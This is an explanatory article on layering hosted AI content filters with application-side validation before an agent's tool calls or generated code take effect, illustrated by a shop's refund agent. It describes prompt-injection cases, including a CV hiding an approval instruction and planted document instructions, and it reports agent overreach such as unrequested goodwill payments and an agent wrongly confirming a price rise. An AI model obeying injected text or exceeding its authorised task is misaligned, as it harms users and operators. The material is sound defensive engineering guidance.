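# Combining hosted AI safety filters with application checks before model-generated code or tool calls run

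## How a model's output becomes an action

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot send a payment or delete a file on its own. Developers give it those abilities by connecting it to ordinary software that reads its output and acts on it.

Two parties can put automatic checks between a model's output and the action it leads to. The company that supplies the model, or the cloud service that runs it, may offer a *hosted filter*, which checks prompts and responses for harmful content such as hate speech. The business that builds the application can add other checks, and only that business has the order database, the refund policy and the list of who may do what. Engineers use the term *guardrail* for an automatic check outside the model that can allow, change or block an input, an output or an action. The path from a user's request to its effect determines where each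 guardrail can run and what information it can use.

### One refund, step by step

An online shop might have a support agent with two tools. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing tools and reading their results. The first tool, `issue_refund`, refunds a customer and needs an order number, amount, currency and reason. The second, `run_report`, executes Python code that the model writes, so the agent can answer questions that no prewritten function covers, such as how much a customer has spent on coffee this year.

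A customer writes that the kettle in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for a refund on it. The order cost £186, including £24 for the kettle.

Her message goes first to the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that receives its output and carries out its requests. The harness assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far, probably the order record, and a description of each tool. The description includes a *schema*, a machine-readable definition of the fields, types and values a message may contain. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the system message, the part of the prompt that holds the operator's instructions. The model processes them as text, like the rest of the prompt.

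The model can answer in prose or with a *tool call*, a structured message in which it names a function and supplies values for it. Those values are the *tool parameters*. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, from the developer of the Claude models, lists an identifier, a name and an input among the fields of such a message. For the kettle, a simplified version looks like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
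  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_number": "48213",
    "amount": 24.00,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reason": "Kettle arrived cracked"
  }
}
```

No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement as a contract in which the model emits a request and other code runs the operation. The harness reads the message, finds the matching function and passes the values to the payment service, which transfers £24. The harness then sends the result back to the model with the earlier conversation. The model either writes to the customer or makes another call, which repeats the process. OpenAI advises developers to assume that a single response may contain several calls, so a refund and a report could arrive together.

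The application's own checks belong between the tool call and the payment, but there is room for them only when the application runs the tool. Anthropic can run web search, code execution and a few other services on its own servers, and the work is usually complete by the time the application sees the response. A shop that used Anthropic's code execution for its reports would generally be unable to inspect the code before it ran. In this example the shop runs both tools itself, which is also the most common arrangement among Anthropic's customers.

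The model chooses every value under `input`, and OpenAI recommends giving it fewer to choose. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the developer can drop the order number from the tool's parameters and supply it in code, so the model can't get it wrong. This helps less with the amount, which depends on what the customer says went wrong.

### Why the output counts as untrusted

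Web programmers have long distrusted user input, and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community known for its ranked lists of software risks, applies the same rule to models. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* covers applications that pass a model's output to other software without enough checking. Whoever writes the prompt can influence the output, so passing it to a database or a payment service is similar to giving that person indirect access to those systems. OWASP advises treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends. These checks, which the application runs before anything acts on the output, are usually called *output validation*. OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, in which people trust a model's answers too much. Improper output handling can cause damage even if nobody reads the output.

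The resulting faults are mostly old ones. In *SQL injection*, an attacker places database commands where a program expected data, and the database executes them. OWASP describes it recurring when an application runs model-written queries without *parameterization*, which means sending values separately from the command so that the database cannot treat a value as an instruction. In *remote code execution*, an outsider runs code of their choosing on someone else's computer. This can happen when an application passes model output directly to a system shell or to a function such as `eval`, which runs the text it receives. Microsoft (2026) disclosed a vulnerability in how Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents, passed model-chosen parameters into code, which could let a malicious prompt run programs on the host machine.

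The old remedies suit `issue_refund` fairly well because its values go into fixed slots, but they suit `run_report` badly because its purpose is to run the model's output as a program. OWASP lists that condition as a vulnerability. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations never to execute model output automatically, which, taken literally, would rule the tool out. A shop that keeps it has to rely on other protections, such as examining the code beforehand and running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach.

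In the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth and became LLM10:2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a web security vendor, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent and notes that the entry's scope grew. OWASP ranked the risks by combining a community vote, weighted at three quarters, with a record of 7,714 incidents. Excessive Agency, which covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, rose from sixth to third. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh, because a wrong answer that drives a tool call becomes a wrong action. The new ranking is therefore a weak reason to check model output less carefully, and it puts more emphasis on output that is well formed but wrong.

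OWASP (2025) published a companion list of risks for agents, which is more relevant to the shop's two tools. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes "tool misuse" as agents using legitimate tools badly because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. That is the danger with `issue_refund`, while the danger with `run_report` is "unexpected code execution".

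### Four questions about a proposed action

Before the harness pays anyone, a developer can have it check four separate things:

- **Content:** is there anything harmful in the text?
- **Form:** does the call have the right fields, with values of the right type?
- **Permission:** do the shop's rules allow this action, for this customer and this order?
- **Intent:** is it what the user wanted?

Suppose the model writes 186.00 where it should have written 24.00 and so refunds the entire order. A content filter finds an order number, a sum, a currency code and a remark about a kettle. None of it is harmful, and a filter that blocked this call would have to block nearly every refund the shop makes. The form is right too, since 186.00 is a number. If the shop lets the agent refund anything up to what the customer paid, the rules permit the payment as well. Only a comparison with the customer's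 message exposes the error. Other versions of the call fail elsewhere:

| Version of the call | Harmful content? | Well formed? | Within the refund limit? | What the customer wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £24, for the kettle | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount given as "twenty-four pounds" | No | No | Unclear until corrected | Probably |
| £1,860 | No | Yes | No | No |
| £186 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
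| £24, with a threat in the reason field | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

An action's content may not show whether it is malicious, even when it looks alarming. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined AgentDojo and WASP, two benchmarks in which text is planted in an agent's surroundings to divert it. For each of the 45 planted tasks, one author described an ordinary situation in which a real user might ask for the same thing. For example, changing the recipient of a recurring payment is theft if the instruction came from a stranger's document, but routine if the user's rent arrangements have changed.

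The exercise shows that content cannot settle the matter. Content may still be informative, because a scenario that a researcher can imagine may be rare. People do sometimes need to send their passport and bank details to an outside address, as in the paper's example of a visa application, but an agent about to do so is still worth checking.

Siu and colleagues propose four tests to apply at every step an agent takes: who issued the command, whether the overall task is authorized, whether the particular action serves that task, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. These tests mostly examine intent in more detail, though they also cover some questions of permission. Testing every step matters because an agent keeps reading as it works, so a request that was harmless at the start can lead to a bad action once the agent has opened the wrong document.

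Permission and intent can also differ in practice. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) distinguishes judging whether an action fits the user's task from testing how an authorization policy handles the exact action the model selected. Intent is harder to establish, partly because people leave out details. The paper cites results for PAuth, a system that derives narrow permissions from the user's task. PAuth authorized all 100 tasks without intervention when their wording was refined, but only 71 with the original wording, because the underspecified requests needed the user's authorization. For example, a customer who writes only "refund me, please" might mean £24 or £186, and checking her message can't establish which.

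### Where bad actions come from

The wrong refund was a plain mistake. Other bad calls come from an agent that oversteps its task, instructions that somebody planted in text the agent reads, or a user acting in bad faith. The source of a bad call affects which of the four questions can detect it.

An agent can take the wrong action by mistake. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about its programming agent, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy. In another case, adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A support agent could similarly cancel the wrong order for a customer with two open orders.

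Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent after it wrongly confirmed a customer's belief that their subscription price would more than double. The price was actually rising from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls, but an email had mistakenly quoted the new price for 24. This agent only stated the error in conversation, but one with a billing tool could have put the wrong price into a tool call parameter.

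**Overreach** occurs when the agent understands the goal but goes further than anyone authorised. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a cooking agent asked to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a brand of pan, so the agent adds a skillet to the cart. Siu and colleagues describe a support agent that looks into one user's failed login and changes the password rules for other people in the organisation. Anthropic finds such behaviour hard to catch because it looks like sensible problem-solving carried past a boundary. In the shop, the agent might add a £10 goodwill payment on top of the kettle.

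*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text a model reads so that the model serves someone other than its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. The shop's agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including return notes and product reviews.

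Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection by making the database treat values separately from commands. A language model has no inherent line between instruction and data, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and calls models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning programs that an outsider can manipulate into misusing their authority. If the model controls tools, an attacker could at worst do anything that direct access to those tools would allow. David C therefore puts more weight on conventional safeguards that constrain the system's actions than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

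**Misuse by the user.** In one of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks a chat feature that writes database queries for one that deletes every table. If nothing checks the query, the tables will be deleted. In the shop, a customer might falsely report that a kettle is cracked. Anthropic's list of threats omits user misuse and instead includes a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A shop has more reason to worry about its users than about a misaligned model, because most of its users are strangers with something to gain.

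An intent check cannot stop a dishonest customer, because she wants the refund she asked for. Stopping her takes a permission rule, such as requiring a photograph or capping the number of claims per year. Overreach often needs an intent check instead, because the shop has allowed the agent to make goodwill payments but nobody wanted this one. Siu and colleagues find a similar split for text attacks. Checking who issued a command does not stop an authenticated user who asks for something forbidden, and checking the wording of a planted instruction does little when the same words would be legitimate from the user.

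## What hosted safety filters check and report

A hosted filter reports its result to the application as an error, a field or a score. An application that doesn't check for this result can treat blocked, partial or unchecked text as a normal answer.

Microsoft's filter for Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which its customers use OpenAI's models, shows how the parts fit together.

### From text to verdict

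A hosted filter consists mainly of *classifiers*, models that sort text into categories. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers for four kinds of harm: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. They check both the prompt and the model's reply, which Microsoft calls the completion, and grade the text in each category as safe, low, medium or high.

The grades measure how severe the content is. On Microsoft's violence scale, "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" is safe. A personal account of violence, written without violent intent, is low. Intimidation and asking how to hurt somebody are medium, and planning an attack on people is high. A customer's message saying she could murder whoever packed her kettle should be graded low at most, provided the classifier detects the figure of speech.

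A *threshold* sets the lowest severity grade that the filter blocks. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists medium as the default for all four categories, so the filter blocks text graded medium or high and lets low-severity text through. Developers can set different thresholds for prompts and completions. They need Microsoft's approval to turn blocking off or to use the annotate-only setting, which attaches the grades to the response without blocking the text.

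According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the content filters in Amazon Bedrock, the model-hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), grade *confidence*, meaning how likely the text is to be harmful, rather than severity. The difference matters for text that is clearly unpleasant but mild. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of low-severity hate, which its default setting allows. Bedrock has a category for insults and would probably assign this one high confidence, in which case even its weakest active setting would block it.

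The two companies also use the same setting names in opposite ways:

| Setting | Microsoft blocks text graded | Bedrock blocks text it considers harmful with |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium or high severity | High confidence |
| Medium | Medium or high severity | Medium or high confidence |
| High | High severity only | Low, medium or high confidence |

A developer who moves from Bedrock to Azure and keeps every filter on "High" goes from the strictest setting to the loosest. Microsoft's documentation makes this mistake easier. Microsoft labels the Low threshold the least restrictive setting, but also says it flags everything from low severity upwards, which would make it the most restrictive. Sending a few test messages is a better way to check how strict a setting is than relying on its label.

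Language also affects how well the filters work. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers on eight languages, including English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, and warns that quality may vary in others. A developer reported on Microsoft's community forum that the filter did not recognise a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting, but that adding the term to a custom blocklist blocked it in prompts.

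### Detectors for prompt attacks

Microsoft uses two separate classifiers for attempts to manipulate the model, and they return a yes or no instead of a severity level. One checks for *user prompt attacks*, in which the user tries to make the model break its rules. The other checks for *indirect attacks*, Microsoft's term for prompt injection through documents or other third-party material.

The indirect-attack detector depends on developers putting *delimiters*, markers that show where a document begins and ends, around outside text when they build the prompt. In Microsoft's example, a line in a document tells the reader to announce a security breach on the company blog. An employee might legitimately ask for the same post, so the detector seems to need the delimiters to distinguish the document's instruction from an employee's request. The shop's developers therefore have to mark product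 reviews and return notes as documents before they reach the model.

Other optional detectors look for personal information, known texts such as song lyrics, and code that matches public repositories. The code detector returns an example source and its licence. It exists for copyright reasons, and a match doesn't indicate whether the code works or is dangerous.

### The signals an application must read

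Web services report the outcome of a request with a numeric status code. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, and 400 means the server rejected it. Microsoft's filter produces four main outcomes when the application asks for the whole reply at once:

| What happened | Status | Where it shows | Text returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply passed | 200 | `finish_reason` is `stop` or `length` | The reply, up to any length limit |
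| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | Error code `content_filter` | None |
| The filter blocked the reply | 200 | `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | Usually none, occasionally part |
| The filter did not run | 200 | `content_filter_error` in the filter results | The reply, unchecked |

Only a blocked prompt produces an error status code, so software that treats every 200 as a good answer will accept the other three outcomes alike. If an application asks for several alternative replies in one request, each has its own `finish_reason`, and the filter may block one while the others pass.

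**Partial results**, which Microsoft says can occur when the filter blocks a longer response, are more dangerous in code than in prose. A customer who receives half a sentence will notice that something is missing. A tool call that stops halfway will usually lack its closing bracket, so the harness will fail to read it. But the first half of a Python script can be valid Python. If the model writes a reporting script that empties a summary table and then refills it, running only the first half leaves the shop with an empty table. Output marked `length` needs the same caution, because it stopped at a limit and may be incomplete for a reason unrelated to safety.

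**The unfiltered response** is the easiest to miss. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft says, "your request still completes without content filtering". The text arrives whole, with a status of 200 and an ordinary `finish_reason`. The only sign is an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". The service *fails open*, meaning it lets output proceed when a check can't run, but the application can still stop there. The developer with the Cantonese blocklist reported getting this error every time.

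The *Content filtering overview* puts the error in a field called `content_filter_results`, but another version of Microsoft's documentation calls the field `content_filter_result`. A harness that checks only one name would miss an error stored under the other. The filter results can also be empty for unrelated reasons, such as an old version of the interface or annotations that haven't been turned on.

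It is safer to require evidence that the filter did run. With annotations on, the response carries a verdict for each category. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* includes a sample response, of which this is a shortened part:

```json
"content_filter_results": {
  "violence": { "filtered": false, "severity": "safe" },
  "protected_material_code": { "detected": true, "filtered": false }
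}
```

The harness can be set to act only if the expected categories are present. It should read both values on the last line, because `"filtered": false` means only that the filter did not block the text. Here, the detector found a match with public code and let it through.

A model can also refuse a request itself, and the filter may have done nothing. In a support answer, Microsoft (2025) distinguished such refusals from filter blocks and noted that they can happen with the filters off. The developer who asked had found that the Responses API, a newer interface to OpenAI's models, marked a request as complete when the prompt was one spelling of *dorayaki*, a Japanese sweet, and as incomplete when it was another. Developers need to record whether the model refused or the filter blocked the request, because loosening the filter would not fix a refusal by the model.

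### When text arrives in pieces

Many applications *stream* a reply, receiving it in pieces while the model is still generating it. The user sees words sooner, but the filter has to check unfinished text.

By default, Microsoft's filter holds back and checks each chunk of text before releasing it, so the application receives only chunks that have passed. But if the filter stops the stream at the fourth chunk, the application already has the first three, which for generated code means an incomplete script.

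The alternative is an *asynchronous filter*, which checks the text in parallel, so the application receives it immediately. *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023) described it as an upcoming preview, and it is now available to all customers. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and recommends this mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants, where the application can remove text after showing it.

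An application can't take back a payment the way it can remove a sentence from a screen. The whole message requesting the kettle refund is under 200 characters, so a harness that acts on each tool call as soon as it is complete could send the £24 before a verdict was due on the text just before the call.

Filter results can arrive after the model has finished writing. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, a short answer to "What is color?", the message with `finish_reason` set to `stop` arrives before the last set of filter results, so a harness that acts on `stop` would act too early. Microsoft also sends a number, `check_offset`, that marks how far the filter has fully checked the text, counting from the start of the prompt. In the same sample, that number is still short of the end of the text when the last results arrive, so a harness that waited for it to reach the end could wait forever.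 The simplest approach is to hold every tool call and script until the stream closes, then read all the filter results. Prose can still appear on the customer's screen as the model writes it.

Bedrock offers the same choice. By default, it scans each chunk before sending it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that in asynchronous mode, inappropriate text may reach the user before the scan detects it and Bedrock blocks later chunks. Bedrock also can't mask personal information in that mode, because it has already sent the information.

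### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

AWS calls its filter Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. A developer builds a guardrail from a menu of policies, and AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six types:

- **Content filters** cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks.
- **Denied topics** are subjects the developer describes in words, such as investment advice.
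- **Word filters** block exact words or phrases.
- **Sensitive information filters** block or mask personal details, including patterns the developer defines.
- **Contextual grounding checks** compare an answer with its source material and with the user's question.
- **Automated Reasoning checks** test an answer against a set of logical rules.

The last two can also catch false claims in text that isn't harmful. However, they check the model's text, and the wrong refund was an error in the model's actions. For a new policy, AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests a *detect mode*, which reports what the guardrail finds without blocking it. Developers can use it to find false alarms before they affect customers.

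A developer can attach the guardrail to each request made through Converse, Bedrock's interface for conversations. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that an attached guardrail does not evaluate tool definitions, the values in a tool call or the results a tool returns, which leaves a large gap for agents. In the shop, it would check the customer's message and the agent's written reply, but not the amount or reason in the refund call. It also would not check the Python sent to `run_report`, because that code is a tool parameter. The prompt-attack filter would not examine product reviews returned by a tool.

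With an attached guardrail, Bedrock sets `stopReason` to `guardrail_intervened` both when it blocks a reply and when it only masks part of one. It replaces a blocked reply with a message the developer wrote in advance, and replaces the masked parts of a reply with placeholders such as `{EMAIL}`. To tell the two cases apart, the application has to turn on tracing, which records in detail what the guardrail did. The trace includes the original, unmasked values, and AWS warns developers not to store it with ordinary logs.

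An application can get around the gap with the `ApplyGuardrail` call, which checks text without running a model. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026) describes a request in which the application sends any text, marks it as input or output, and names the guardrail to use. The shop could send the refund reason or the finished script before acting on it, and a product review before the agent reads it. AWS has published a sample hook that runs this check on tool parameters and tool results.

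The response contains an `action`, which is either `NONE` or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, an assessment for each policy, and some output text. If the guardrail does nothing, the output is empty. If it masks something, the output is the altered text, and a harness that runs it in place of the original can break a valid action. For example, a script meant to look up orders for Alice Henderson would instead look for a customer named `{NAME}`, and the resulting report would probably show no purchases by Henderson. For tool parameters and code, it makes more sense to treat masking as a warning and run either the original or nothing.

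In June, AWS introduced `InvokeGuardrailChecks`, a call that leaves more of the decision to the application (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). It returns numerical scores, and the application decides whether to block, pass, retry or log. The shop could stop a refund when the violence score is high and only log the score when it is moderate. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* (2026) explains that the score for harmful content measures severity, while the score for personal information measures confidence. The older Bedrock content filters grade confidence, so a threshold tuned for them may not suit the new call.

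### What the code filter looks for

In November 2025 AWS extended these policies to program code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds support for coding use cases* (2025) says the filters detect harmful content in comments, in variable and function names, and in *string literals*, the pieces of text written inside a program. Content filters and denied topics require the Standard tier to do this. The extension covers twelve programming languages, according to Htut's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails expands support for code domain*.

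AWS's *Code domain support* gives examples of what the filter detects. In one, a user asks the model to complete a Python function whose description mentions finding films with nudity, and the filter places the request in the sexual category. In another, a short program has an instruction to the model hidden in a string, and the filter detects it as a prompt attack. In others, the filter detects a password, a bank account number and a programmer's name in a comment.

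These findings are useful because a model may copy a password or private key into a script, and a filter can catch it before anyone saves the file. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* recommends checking finished code at that point, and checking the inputs of tools that write files or run commands. The examples also show how filters can raise false alarms. A family streaming service might need that film function to hide the results from children. The shop's reports will often contain customers' names, so a rule that blocked every name would block ordinary work.

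None of this establishes that code is safe to run. Suppose the model writes the following for `run_report`:

```python
# Tidy the order list before counting coffee sales
orders.delete(where="total < 500")
```

The script contains a polite comment, ordinary names and a string with no personal information. It is harmless if `orders` is a temporary copy, but it deletes nearly every order the shop has taken if `orders` is the live database. The text sent to the filter doesn't show which one `orders` will refer to when the program runs.

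AWS says the filter analyses programming logic, among other things, and can help detect an intent to inject malicious code. But the fault in this script is a mistake, so there is no malicious intent to detect. A developer could also define a denied topic about deleting records, which might catch this script but would also block one that properly deleted a temporary copy. A filter that classifies text does not track what a program does with its data. *Static analysis*, which examines code for faults without running it, comes closer to doing so.

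Length is another limitation. The sample code in AWS's best-practices post sends each file to the guardrail in pieces of 1,000 characters, so no single check covers all of a longer program. A harmless-looking line near the end may depend on something defined at the start.

### Other providers

OpenAI offers its classifiers as a separate service. Its moderation endpoint accepts text or images and returns an overall flag, along with a verdict and a score for each category of harm. The endpoint does not block anything, so it protects an application only if the application acts on the results.

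Google's Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. They act on the probability that content is harmful, so they are closer to Bedrock's content filters than to Microsoft's. The API returns a block reason when it rejects a prompt, and a finish reason of `SAFETY` when it stops a reply. Google Cloud also sells Model Armor, which resembles `ApplyGuardrail`. The application sends it a prompt or a response, which may come from another company's model, and Model Armor reports any harmful content, prompt injection, sensitive data or malicious links it finds.

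Since the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's API has returned `refusal` in the field that gives the reason a response ended when Anthropic's classifiers interrupt a streamed reply. The status code is still 200, and part of the reply may already have arrived. A harness written for Microsoft's `content_filter` value would not detect `refusal`, so a team that changes providers has to rewrite that check even if its tools stay the same.

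## Validating tool parameters

Hosted filters don't check whether a refund is for the right amount, so the harness has to test the values itself.

Suppose the shop also sells in the United States. A customer there returns a coffee grinder from order 51977, which cost $80, and asks for the money back. The model adds a zero:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "input": {
    "order_number": "51977",
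    "amount": 800,
    "currency": "USD",
    "reason": "Grinder returned unused"
  }
}
```

The harness can put this call through five checks:

| Check | What the harness does | Result for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | Reads the text as JSON, the notation used above | Passes |
| Schema | Compares the fields and types with the tool's schema | Passes, because 800 is a number |
| Standard form | Converts the amount to whole cents | Becomes 80,000 cents |
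| Range and allow-list | Tests the amount against a $2,000 limit and the currency against a list | Passes |
| Trusted record | Compares the amount with what the customer paid | Fails, because the order cost $80 |

The sequence matters because each check depends on the ones before it. The harness can't look up an order until it has a usable order number, and it can't compare two amounts until both are in cents.

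### Parsing and the schema

*Parsing* turns a message's text into data a program can use. It fails if the text isn't valid JSON, which can happen when a reply is cut off. Some software repairs broken messages by guessing the missing part, but asking the model for a new call is safer when the call makes a payment.

The schema check has three parts in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), which describes a rule-based validator for tool calls. The function must exist, the parameter names must match the schema with no required ones missing, and each value must have the right type. A schema for the refund tool, in OpenAI's format, could look like this:

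```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "strict": true,
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{5}$" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "description": "In pounds or dollars, not pence or cents" },
      "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["GBP", "USD"] },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "amount", "currency", "reason"],
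    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `pattern` limits order numbers to five digits, and the `enum` lists the permitted values. The last line rules out any field that isn't in the schema.

A schema is only useful while it matches the tool it describes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns of "implementation drift", in which developers change a tool without updating its schema. The paper recommends tying each tool to a version number and a hash of its schema, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the schema does. It also recommends reviewing the rules for the tool after every change.

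### Schema-constrained generation

Providers can also prevent most schema errors while the model is writing. A model writes one *token*, or short piece of text, at a time. In *schema-constrained generation*, which providers call structured outputs, the provider converts the schema into a grammar and, at each step, rules out every token that would break it. If the schema requires `amount` to be a number, for example, the model can't write "twenty-four pounds" there.

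Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Claude might supply `"two"` or `"2"` without the strict setting, but always supplies `2` with it. The setting also ensures that the model names a tool that exists. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced the feature as a beta that November, and it became generally available in February 2026.

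Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists exceptions to the guarantee. A refusal or a reply that reaches its length limit may not fit the schema. Claude may also return an `enum` value with different capitalization, and nothing in the response signals the difference. If the shop replaced its free-text reason with a list that included "Arrived damaged", a harness that required an exact match could reject "Arrived Damaged". Anthropic advises ignoring case when comparing these values.

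Providers differ in their support for numerical limits. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a schema can set a minimum and maximum for numbers, except with fine-tuned models (those given extra training on a customer's own data). Anthropic returns a 400 error for a schema that contains these limits, and AWS lists them as unsupported in Bedrock. Google's *Structured outputs* lists them as supported for Gemini, but unsupported schema properties are ignored. `pattern` is not on Google's list, so a developer could rely on the five-digit rule without learning that it had no effect. Enforcing such limits in the application's own code avoids the problem with every provider.

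None of these providers guarantees that the parameter values will be correct. Google tells developers to validate them in the application because they may not be "semantically correct", and OpenAI says that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes".

The constraint can even encourage the model to invent a value. OpenAI warns that a model may hallucinate when the input is unrelated to the schema, because it still tries to fill the fields. If a customer never gives an order number and the model calls `issue_refund` anyway, it must still supply five digits and may invent them. OpenAI requires every field to be present but lets developers accept `null`, the JSON value for an empty field. If the model returns `null`, the harness can have the agent ask the customer for the order number.

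In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that follow a schema also fill it with correct values. They gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with a checked answer key. On 5,000 text records, the median model matched the schema 97.5% of the time, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values right. GPT-5.4 matched the schema on 99.97% of the records, but its entire answer was correct on fewer than half. In a test on meeting transcripts, one model gave a product's target age group as 25 to 35 instead of 15 to 35, an error that a schema check would not catch.

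The main runs included the schema only in the prompt. For three models, Singh and colleagues also had the provider enforce it, using 115 meeting transcripts. With enforcement on, the share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points, and the share of GPT-5.4's records that matched the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%. The drop may come from replies that reached the length limit, which the provider's guarantee doesn't cover, but it is still a good reason for the harness to keep its own schema check.

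These error rates probably overstate the danger for a refund tool. The scoring marks "United States" wrong if the answer key has "American", and the researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The test also requires linking facts across several paragraphs, which is harder than copying an order number from a short conversation.

### Converting values to one standard form

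The kettle's price could arrive as `24`, as `24.00` or, under a looser schema, as `"£24"`. *Canonicalization* converts such variants to one standard form. For money, that form is often whole pence or cents, because computers store many decimal fractions only approximately. If a value has two plausible readings, as the date 03/04/2026 does, refusing the call is safer than guessing.

The conversion has to come before the checks that depend on it. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that check a value before converting it. In its example, a program accepts any file path that begins with the name of a permitted folder. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so a path can begin in the permitted folder and lead outside it. The corrected program works out the real location and checks that instead. MITRE also warns against decoding a value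 twice, because the second decoding can change a value that has already passed the check.

Units need the same care. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), a study of how well models judge the parameters in tool calls, dropped two pairs of candidate values (5.0 and 0.05, 16 and 1600) from one test because the schema didn't specify the unit, so either value in a pair could have been right. The description of `amount` in the shop's schema specifies the unit to prevent this ambiguity.

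Software between the check and the tool can also change a value's meaning. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined agents that operate programs through windows and buttons. It found that a call can satisfy the schema and still run the wrong operation if an *adapter*, the code that translates the call for the tool, changes what a parameter means. Suppose the shop's harness converts dollars to cents, and an adapter written by another team repeats the conversion. A correct $80 refund passes every check and goes out as $8,000. To prevent this, the shop can convert once and run the remaining checks on the exact message the payment service will receive.

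### Ranges, allow-lists and trusted records

A range test rejects values that could never be right. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one, because a payment service might treat a negative refund as a charge. But the upper limit has to allow the largest refund the shop would pay, so $800 passes the test.

An *allow-list* is a list of permitted values or actions, and the application refuses everything else. It suits fields with few possible values, such as currency. A list of forbidden values is weaker because somebody has to think of every bad one in advance.

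Neither test can tell $80 from $800. For that the harness needs the order itself:

```python
order = orders.find(order_number)
if order is None or order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
    refuse("No such order for this customer")
if currency != order.currency:
    refuse("The currency does not match the order")
if amount_cents > order.paid_cents - order.refunded_cents:
    refuse("The refund exceeds what remains of the payment")
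```

The customer paid 8,000 cents and has had nothing back, so the last rule refuses 80,000.

The comparison works only if the model cannot influence the record. The harness should fetch the order from the database, even if the prompt already contains a copy, and take the customer's identity from the login session. The first refusal message is the same whether the order is missing or belongs to someone else, because the agent might repeat a more specific message and so confirm that the order exists.

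Subtracting earlier refunds catches a repeated call only if the earlier refund is already in the record. If two refund calls arrive in the same response and the harness handles them in parallel, both may pass before either payment appears there. The database therefore has to check the balance and reserve the refund in a single step.

The mistaken £186 refund for the £24 kettle would still pass, because that customer had paid £186. The shop could replace the `amount` parameter with an item number and have the harness look up the price. The model could then no longer misstate the price, though it could still pick the wrong item. A looked-up price would not suit partial refunds, such as £5 off for a scratch. Permission rules would separately determine whether the agent may pay any of these sums without a manager's approval.

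Research on programming agents suggests that checking tool calls against the real environment finds far more faults than checking them against the schema. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 120,801 tool calls and confirmed that 9,595 could not work in the environment where the agent made them. Only about 13% of these invalid calls broke the tool's schema. More than 85% relied on a file, folder, package or function that did not exist or was not where the agent assumed.

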